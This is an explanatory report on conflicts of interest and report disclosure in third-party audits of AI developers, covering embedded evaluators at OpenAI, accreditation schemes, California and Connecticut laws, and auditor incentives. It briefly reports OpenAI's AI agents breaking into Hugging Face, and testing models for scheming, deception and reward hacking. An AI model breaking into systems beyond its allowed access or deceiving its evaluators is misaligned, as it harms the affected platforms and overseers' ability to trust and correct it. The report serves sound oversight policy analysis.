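# Conflicts of Interest and Report Disclosure in Third-Party Audits of AI Developers

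## What a third-party audit of an AI developer is and who takes part

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a company's claims or its compliance with a standard and reports a conclusion. Listed companies have their accounts audited every year, and makers of food and consumer goods have their plants and products audited. The companies that build the most capable AI models adopted the practice late. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that most outside assessments of AI still relied on public information and on products that anyone could use.

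A third-party audit of an AI developer has an auditee, the company under examination, and an auditor. The auditor is usually an AI evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or reviews how a developer manages risk, often with access to non-public information. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic's chief executive had pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive had endorsed the idea.

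### Kinds of audit

In an internal audit, a company's own employees check its work and report to its managers or board. They know the most about the company, but their careers depend on it, and they may have to delay its plans. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. A business partner may also do the checking, as when a bank inspects the security of a developer whose model it plans to use. The bank has good reason to be thorough, but it looks after its own interests and seldom shares what it finds. A third-party auditor is neither part of the developer nor its business partner, and its conclusion is meant for people who did not take part in the audit.

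Audits also differ in what they examine. A model evaluation tests what one AI model can do or tends to do. OpenAI, for example, had outside teams test how long GPT-5 could work by itself, whether it would scheme or deceive, how feasible its laboratory plans were and how well it could attack computer systems. In a certification, a certification body audits a company against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI systems, and issues a certificate if the company passes. The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures for managing AI risk and follows them, but it is poor evidence that any particular model is safe.

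An audit of a whole company covers its models, hardware, information security and how its managers make decisions about safety. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" for this kind of audit, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that a sound test of one component can still mislead readers who take it for a test of the whole. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example. Outside evaluators used to test the final version of a model shortly before release, which could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator, and staff of several evaluators co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*,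 so both papers argue for more of the work that their authors' organisations do, although the argument about timing holds regardless of that interest.

Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at the safety group Redwood Research, also distinguishes producing facts from analysing evidence. An evaluator who measures whether a model can help with a cyberattack produces a fact. When METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analysed evidence gathered mostly by Anthropic. Buck suspects that the two jobs need quite different skills and sees no strong reason for one organisation to do both.

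### One engagement from start to finish

Developers and evaluators usually keep their contracts private, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which the non-profit research lab's staff would work inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026.

Somebody has to decide that an audit should happen and pick the auditor. Under the client-pays model, which is common in other industries, the auditee does both. OpenAI picked four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and announced them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Nobody had forced the company to do this, as the newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, so it could also have chosen no auditor at all.

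The contract covers payment, confidentiality and staffing. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, while OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening people who will see trade secrets is clearly reasonable, but it also lets the auditee exclude someone whose questions it would rather not face. An outsider would struggle to tell which reason was behind a refusal.

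The audit scope is the sites, systems, risks and period that the audit covers, and it limits what the audit can conclude. Transluce, for example, will examine the tests that OpenAI runs on models late in their training to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored). Its report may establish whether those tests work well. A second assessment, which the two organisations hope to begin in early 2027, would cover whether OpenAI takes the results into account when it decides on a release.

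Access determines how much of that scope the auditor can inspect. Transluce will see a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and the raw "chains of thought" in which models reason before they answer. It will also see selected tests, many transcripts and some of the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access comparable to an employee's, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Access to staff is more restricted than access to files. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance; if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.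 Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that nobody has yet set standards for embedded work.

Next the auditor gathers evidence by running tests, reading records and questioning staff. Time usually limits this work, and the auditee often decides how much the auditor gets. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated inside OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The investigators acknowledged that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents because there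 was so much material, though they rated the agents' judgement well below that of human researchers.

The auditor then writes a draft and shows it to the company. Brundage and colleagues think this is fair if the company can correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication and can ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be redacted. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI has also asked assessors in general for time to fix the problems they find before they publish. Computer security has a similar custom, because publishing a vulnerability before it is fixed invites attacks. Disagreements between Transluce and OpenAI go to a contact person, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes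 that committee as independent and can approach it directly, but every route of appeal is within OpenAI's own structure.

Transluce decides what the final report says and whether to publish it, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. The board committee will get the complete findings, while the public will get those about released models.

The users of an audit are customers, investors, insurers and officials, most of whom had no part in it. Brundage and colleagues expect them to rely on a shared audit in place of checks that few of them could carry out alone. The audited developer can still influence what these users learn by advertising a good result without stating the audit's scope. Developers also change their systems constantly, so a conclusion that was right at the time of the audit may mislead within weeks.

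### Independence, and why outsiders need it

An auditor has a conflict of interest when a financial, career or other interest could bias its judgement, whether or not it does. The definition includes potential bias because actual bias is so hard to observe. For the same reason, accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if such interests don't influence their conclusions. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would see no reason in their circumstances to doubt their independence. An auditor can have either one without the other. For example, an evaluator who owns shares in the developer being audited may still report honestly, while a colleague whose disclosures show no conflict may soften a finding to please a friend.

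Besides money, an evaluator may have an interest in keeping its access to the developer. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, who says that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This concern fits the Transluce pilot fairly well. Transluce has given up the fee, but it still hopes for broader access in 2027 on terms that OpenAI has yet to settle. Outsiders may fairly take that into account, though it is no evidence that Transluce will hold anything back. Transluce's promise to publish which requests OpenAI declined is a sensible response to the concern.

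Evaluators also face doubts unrelated to the auditee. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics who distrust that movement may suspect these evaluators of overstating the danger, whereas Bauer-Kahan worries that they will understate it.

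Appearances matter more because readers cannot redo the audit. Many of the relevant details are confidential, some because criminals could use them, and Brundage and colleagues add that most readers would need an expert to interpret them. How much readers must trust the auditor depends on the kind of statement the auditor makes. If an evaluator reports that a model completed a certain attack, readers who cannot check this need only believe that the evaluator is not lying. If the evaluator reports that the risk looks acceptable based on private facts, readers must also trust the evaluator's judgement, which they cannot test. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", not as an insult, for reports whose conclusions rest on facts they leave out. Such reports protect secrets, but they are also where a biased auditor would be hardest to catch.

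### Who audits AI developers

The best-known evaluators are small. CNBC described an industry worth trillions of dollars that was now seeking help from a handful of groups, mostly non-profits. Three people investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Commercial firms do some of the work. Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and will use them at OpenAI mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited assurance of AI systems. The four largest accounting firms are far bigger than any of these, with hundreds of thousands of employees each. They have long experience testing companies' controls and records,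 but much less experience probing models for deception.

Governments also run evaluators. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. A public institute doesn't need fees from developers, but it answers to politicians. The American body, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In 2026, California and Connecticut passed laws on state-approved private auditors, known as independent verification organizations.

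### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for advanced AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* names the executives: Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits:

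1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to unintended hacking by the models themselves.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
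4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal and external auditors and sees that the company remedies what they find.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review found that it provides for no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. The signatories conceded that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

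The text sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no duty to publish their reports, and it gives the government no part in selecting them. It also prescribes no testing method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. The phrase "operating as intended" refers to the company's own intentions, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls met this description. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, reasonably asked who audits the AI auditors.

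ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has presented its four November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. thezvi objected that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The accord asks an external auditor for something close to that check. On 3 December administration officials met the signatories again, with SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, four weeks after the meeting, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date as well.

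## How auditing bodies are accredited, licensed and registered

Under the White House accord, a signatory may hire a newly opened audit firm. In older industries, somebody usually vets an auditor first. An accreditation body may check that the auditor is competent and impartial. A government may license auditors, which makes it illegal to work without a licence, or designate particular auditors for particular jobs. Registration is weaker than any of these, because the auditor only supplies information about itself and the authority adds its name to a list. The term "registered auditor" may lead customers to think that somebody has examined the auditor.

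### The chain behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI. Schellman issued the certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditation body, had checked Schellman's competence and impartiality.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not certify anyone. A developer that wants a certificate picks a certification body and signs a contract with it. The certification body's auditors read the developer's documents to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and inspect records to check whether it follows its own procedures. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year. The developer pays for all of this.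 The certification body pays the accreditation body, which reviews its procedures and files and sends people to watch some of its auditors at work.

Accreditation bodies judge certification bodies against two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every body that certifies management systems, whether for quality, the environment or AI. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. ISO published it in July 2025, six months after Anthropic's announcement, so the accreditation body had to decide without the published standard whether Schellman could certify AI management systems.

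ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. A certification body must identify anything that could bias it, including its ownership, finances and contracts, and show how it removes or reduces the risk. It may not advise a company on setting up a management system and then certify that system, or run the company's internal audits. Under the standard, two years is the minimum gap between advice and certification, and a consultant who helped the company must stay off the audit for the same period.

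These rules deal fairly well with the risk that an auditor will approve its own advice, but they do much less about the risk that being paid by the client will bias the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality but permits it. The certification body must manage the threat itself, and the accreditation body checks that it does.

Accreditation bodies also depend on fees from the organisations they assess, the certification bodies. If an accreditation body suspends its largest customer for passing companies that should have failed, it loses those fees. In the United States, where several accreditation bodies compete, the customer could also move to a more lenient one. Accreditation bodies review one another under an international arrangement, but the reviewers come from organisations that will later face the same kind of review, which gives them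 a reason to soften their criticism. These reviewers also see the evidence only indirectly, through files on how an accreditation body checked an auditor's review of the developer's files, so a well-written report of a careless audit could pass every stage.

A 2008 EU regulation limits each member state to a single national accreditation body, which must work on a non-profit basis and may not compete with those of other member states. This reduces accreditors' incentive to be lenient, because certification bodies have little opportunity to shop around, though they still pay fees to their accreditor. Accreditation is optional for ISO/IEC 42001, so any firm may audit a developer against the standard and sell it a certificate. Customers who want to know whether the firm was accredited have to look for the accreditation body's mark.

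### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, an organisation that wants to assess high-risk AI systems applies to a public body, the notifying authority of its member state. The authority examines the application, or has the national accreditation body do so, and then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. If nobody objects, the applicant becomes a notified body. The officials who decide must be different from those who assessed the applicant, and the authority may not sell assessments or commercial advice.

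Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its name), of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent companies that do. The article also prohibits activities that threaten independent judgement, including consultancy. A notified body must keep what it learns confidential, carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability, and have enough in-house expertise to judge its subcontractors' work.

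These rules on outside business are stricter than ISO's, which let a certification body advise a company as long as it waits before certifying it. But the provider still pays the notified body, and the Act lets the provider choose which one to use, so a provider that dislikes one may try another. The main exception is biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities, which a public supervisory authority assesses instead.

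Most providers of high-risk systems will never deal with a notified body. For AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and most of the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need a notified body unless they have fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply) or the Commission's equivalent specifications. Progress on standards can therefore reduce the number of outside audits. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through whatever assessment the law for that product already requires.

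General-purpose models such as GPT-5 or Claude do not need to be assessed by a notified body. The Commission's AI Office supervises them, and the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The EU's most developed system for approving auditors therefore hardly applies to the models that most worry safety researchers, although it would cover a company that built one into a diagnostic device, for example.

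The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The duties of providers of high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the harmonised standards were late, so in 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, notified bodies will have little compulsory work under the Act.

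### California's register of AI auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The final text of the first, published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" unless they are on the register.

A covered AI audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53, California's main safety law for advanced AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether a developer's controls meet that duty would count. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack probably would not count. The audit promised in the White House accord also seems to fall outside the definition, unless it examined controls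 that state law also requires. METR and Apollo Research might be able to do much of their current work without registering.

To register under AB 1405, an auditor gives its name and contact details, lists the California laws it audits against and any accreditations it holds, and describes its services in no more than 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that identifies the standards it uses and its grounds for claiming that its methods are accurate. It may remove trade secrets from this document. The agency publishes the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. AB 1405 does not require the agency to test whether the methods work. An auditor with poor methods could therefore register if it described them honestly, although it would break the law if it sent out a team without the knowledge and skills to do the job.

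Most of the substantive rules govern the conduct of registered auditors. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. The auditor also may not evaluate its own work, including any system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company. This rule could disqualify evaluators from some work in their second year, because an auditor must suggest remedies, where appropriate, for the deficiencies it finds. If it then accepts a contract to put one of them in place, it can no longer audit that part of the company.

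An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous twelve months, the person worked for the audited company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or took a material part in it. For example, an engineer who left OpenAI's safety testing team in March could not audit that testing in December, but a former OpenAI salesperson could.

The rules are looser for auditors who move to a company they audited than for people who move the other way. Nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company until the audit ends. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from joining the company for twelve months afterward, but legislators removed this. That was a real loss, because AI developers pay well and hire from the same small group of specialists as evaluators do, and an auditor who hopes for an offer can keep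 quiet about it until the report is finished. The agency may adopt further professional standards on independence, so it might be able to restore the waiting period.

The law has different rules for accountants. It treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own professional standards, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. They can meet the rules on the contents of reports in a similar way. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its usual procedures and reports back. There is a decent case for this, since accountants already have a detailed code and a regulator with experience of enforcing it. But the board knows much less about judging the technical quality of an AI developer's audit, and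 large accounting firms also earn money by advising companies on AI. How well this works will depend a good deal on how strictly the board interprets its independence rules in a field that is new to it.

The agency may remove an auditor from the register for any violation and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix or contest the problem. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, and an auditor may not punish an employee who makes one. The law does not require the agency to inspect registered auditors on its own initiative.

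Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registration scheme would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. Registration fees may recover the scheme's reasonable cost but no more. If fifty auditors split even the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, a negligible expense for a large accounting firm but a significant one for a small non-profit. The final scheme may cost less, and the Legislature could decide to fund part of it.

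### Designation under SB 813

The second law creates a higher status, the independent verification organization (IVO). Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency may designate an auditor as an IVO if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI systems' risks and in identifying measures and methods for assessing them. Applicants submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency will therefore have to judge applicants' competence, which registration under AB 1405 does not require.

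The Legislature left the exact criteria to the agency but required it to consider whether an IVO employs people with sufficient technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, is independent of the assessed company in its operations and management, and reaches its conclusions free of that company's control. The law is more definite about payment. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the result.

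It would therefore be illegal to pay an auditor $1 million plus a further $500,000 if the model passes, but lawful to pay $1 million whatever the result, even if both sides understand that a harsh report would make another contract next year unlikely. The ban covers the crudest form of the client-pays conflict but not the ordinary form, in which the auditor has a reason to please the client to win repeat work.

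The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must address conflicts of interest that impair independence, failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations in applications or audit reports, inadequate documentation and cybersecurity lapses. They must also cover any conduct that gives reasonable grounds to question an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding or governance that are relevant to its independence. An IVO that came to rely on one developer for most of its income would presumably have to disclose that reliance.

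Conflicts of interest could also arise in writing the criteria. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups to advise on standards, procedures and criteria, and these groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' employers would all benefit from criteria that are easy to meet, although the engineers know how the systems work and rivals may monitor one another. The agency makes the final decision, so the working groups would have the most influence if its own staff lack the expertise to disagree with them.

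As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over injury or property damage would have had an affirmative defence, meaning it could have escaped liability by proving that its model was certified at the time. A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to overcome with evidence. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes another draft, which would have had a new commission set standards. The final law includes neither the commission nor the liability protection.

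In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can show the jury a good audit, and the injured person can argue that it was too narrow, was too old or missed something obvious. Dropping the liability shield seems wise, because if a certificate could defeat a lawsuit, developers would pay a great deal for one and would have every reason to look for the auditor least likely to refuse it.

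Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 explicitly allows companies to develop, deploy and operate AI in California without one, and AB 1405 applies only to audits that take place. A developer could therefore avoid the new rules by hiring no auditor, or by hiring one for work outside the definition of a covered audit.

### Earlier deadlines and the November recommendations

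Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which brings forward two of the agency's statutory deadlines.

| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the application process and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

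Auditors will be able to register for thirteen months before registration becomes mandatory. The duties in AB 1405 apply to registered auditors, so during those months an auditor that registers early accepts rules that a competitor can avoid by waiting. Newsom will have left office before either new deadline. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, could revise the order, but only the Legislature can change the dates in the laws.

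The order also asked the agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November 2026, with help from national experts. The agency was to consider whether large developers should have to host IVOs on site for regular audits. It was also to consider whether IVOs should verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether they should keep checking that a developer can shut its models down.

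*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a framework in which the state itself would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to accept independent testing and verification throughout the training, development and deployment of their models. The four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. In 2019, she and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators for AI.

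CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a proposal under which California would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or lacked technical expertise. The agency also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire their own. The month before, Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. Licensing would not remove this pressure if developers still chose their auditors, so the assignment proposal is arguably more important.

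Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, carry out continuing assessments and have sufficient access to the models, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposal would also add a surcharge to the fees that companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would be a modest tax on developers if audits were compulsory, but it would discourage audits if they stayed voluntary.

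None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, and Anthropic has welcomed the attention to independent evaluation.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut is starting on a smaller scale, with a 2026 AI law, SB 5, that provides for a pilot of up to five independent verification organizations. The cap lets officials get to know each verifier and learn from mistakes before they approve more. It also makes selection important, because a place in the pilot could give an organization an advantage over later applicants.

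The verifiers will have fewer state safety rules to check against than their counterparts in California. FPF's *SB 5 in Five* explains that the 39-section law mostly concerns other matters, such as companion chatbots, social media and layoff notices. The law protects employees of advanced AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but unlike California's SB 53, it does not require developers to publish a safety framework or report critical incidents. Employers who use AI in hiring must notify applicants but do not have to conduct a bias audit.

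Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the enacted version of SB 5, giving another party access to a model does not count as deploying it if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore let an outside evaluator test an unreleased model without the test counting as a deployment.

### Objections to accreditation by individual states

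Some critics object that separate state rules will fragment the field. An evaluator with a dozen technical staff could have to file applications, pay fees and follow different independence rules in each of several states. Existing rules already differ. A consultant who advised a developer on a system eighteen months ago must still stay off an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of that system, but California's twelve-month rule would not exclude an employee who left the developer eighteen months ago. Accounting firms have departments to handle this work, so fragmentation would probably hurt small non-profits most, which have much of the experience in testing models for dangerous behaviour.

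Supporters reply that the uniform national system critics prefer does not exist. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues that California has to lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to do so (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The philanthropy Omidyar Network (2026) backed both California bills as complementary parts of one framework. SB 813 also directs the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept reports that companies commissioned for similar requirements elsewhere. Other governments may copy California, which would reduce fragmentation but also spread the state's mistakes. Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United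 States and abroad.

Accrediting AI auditors is difficult because the underlying science is weak. A body that accredits a blood-testing laboratory knows what a correct result looks like, but AI evaluators often do not. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. A state that approves auditors under these conditions may end up checking paperwork because it knows how to do that.

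AB 1405 makes some allowance for this by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. Supporters can also point out that many of the rules don't depend on the science. A regulator can forbid an auditor from auditing its own work or taking a bonus for a pass without having a reliable test for deception, so it makes sense to regulate independence now. The argument is weaker for judgements of competence, for which the agency has to publish criteria by May 2027. It could reasonably begin with narrow designations for the kinds of testing that evaluators do best and leave the rest until the methods improve.

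Official approval may also lead people to trust an auditor more than they should. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". California will publish notices that it endorses neither registered auditors nor the AI systems they examine, though few people are likely to read them. Refusing to approve any auditors would not remove the danger, because developers already advertise outside assessments by organisations that no public body has checked. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that public claims about AI safety rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. It proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, on the view that an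 evaluator's competence is of limited use while its income depends on the company it evaluates.

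## How being chosen and paid by the client biases auditors

Under the client-pays model, even a skilled, licensed auditor that owns no shares in the company it examines can have a financial reason to go easy on it. The auditor can lose its next contract if its report is harsh, but a mild report may not harm the auditor for years.

### When an honest report pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious failure at a client and can either report it or leave it out. Which choice earns the auditor more depends on four quantities:

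- V is the value of the fees it expects from the client in future.
- p is the added chance of losing the client if it reports the failure.
- L is what it loses if it leaves the failure out and someone later exposes this. The loss includes lawsuits, fines and the departure of other clients.
- q is the chance of that exposure.

On average, reporting costs the auditor pV and silence costs it qL. The auditor gains from an honest bad report only if

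qL > pV

A hypothetical auditor earns 2 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years, so the client is worth 10 million (V). An unfavorable report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points (p = 0.4). Being exposed for a falsely favorable report would cost 30 million (L), but the chance of that is only 5% (q = 0.05). Reporting honestly therefore costs the auditor an expected 0.4 × 10 million = 4 million and saves 0.05 × 30 million = 1.5 million, leaving it 2.5 million worse off. For honesty to pay, q must exceed pV/L = 4/30, or about 0.13, which is nearly three times its assumed value.

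The threshold moves a good deal with the auditor's circumstances:

| Circumstances | V | p | L | Honesty pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 million | 0.4 | 30 million | 0.13 |
| The auditor also sells the client 2 million a year of consulting | 20 million | 0.4 | 30 million | 0.27 |
| The client can easily find a more lenient auditor | 10 million | 0.8 | 30 million | 0.27 |
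| The auditor is small and has only 10 million to lose | 10 million | 0.4 | 10 million | 0.40 |

The inequality measures the financial pressure on an auditor but does not predict what any particular auditor will do, since many people report honestly even when they lose money by it. It also leaves out the harm to everyone else. If a missed failure costs the public a billion, the auditor loses only what courts and regulators make it pay and the business of customers who leave, and it cannot lose more than it has. Most AI evaluators are small, so the threat of a lawsuit may deter them less than it would a large accounting firm. Delay also weakens the deterrent, because at an interest rate of 7%, a loss ten years away counts for about half as much today.

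### Fear of losing the contract

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people, most of them employees of the mine's owner, Vale. ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) recounts that a Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable four months earlier.

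TÜV SÜD's own staff had doubted that the dam would pass. BBC's *Brazil dam* quotes an internal email of May 2018 about studies of liquefaction, in which solid waste starts to behave like a liquid: "everything points that it won't pass". In the company's analyses, the dam fell short of the official safety level. According to investigators, the staff got around this by changing how they certified the dam and attaching conditions, such as a ban on nearby explosions, which was hard to follow at a working mine.

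Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* reports that Vale had meanwhile hired Tractebel, a subsidiary of the French energy company Engie, to provide the certificate due in September 2018. Tractebel refused, and Vale went back to TÜV SÜD, which signed. The BBC reports that two companies refused to approve the dam and lost the work. TÜV SÜD had contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site, and there is some evidence that its inspectors worried about these contracts. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, prosecutors alleged that Vale executives had pressed a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign "or risk losing the contract". Vale replied that the engineer's accusation pointed at "no one but himself", as *Brazil's Vale asks court for inspection firm documents on burst dam* reported.

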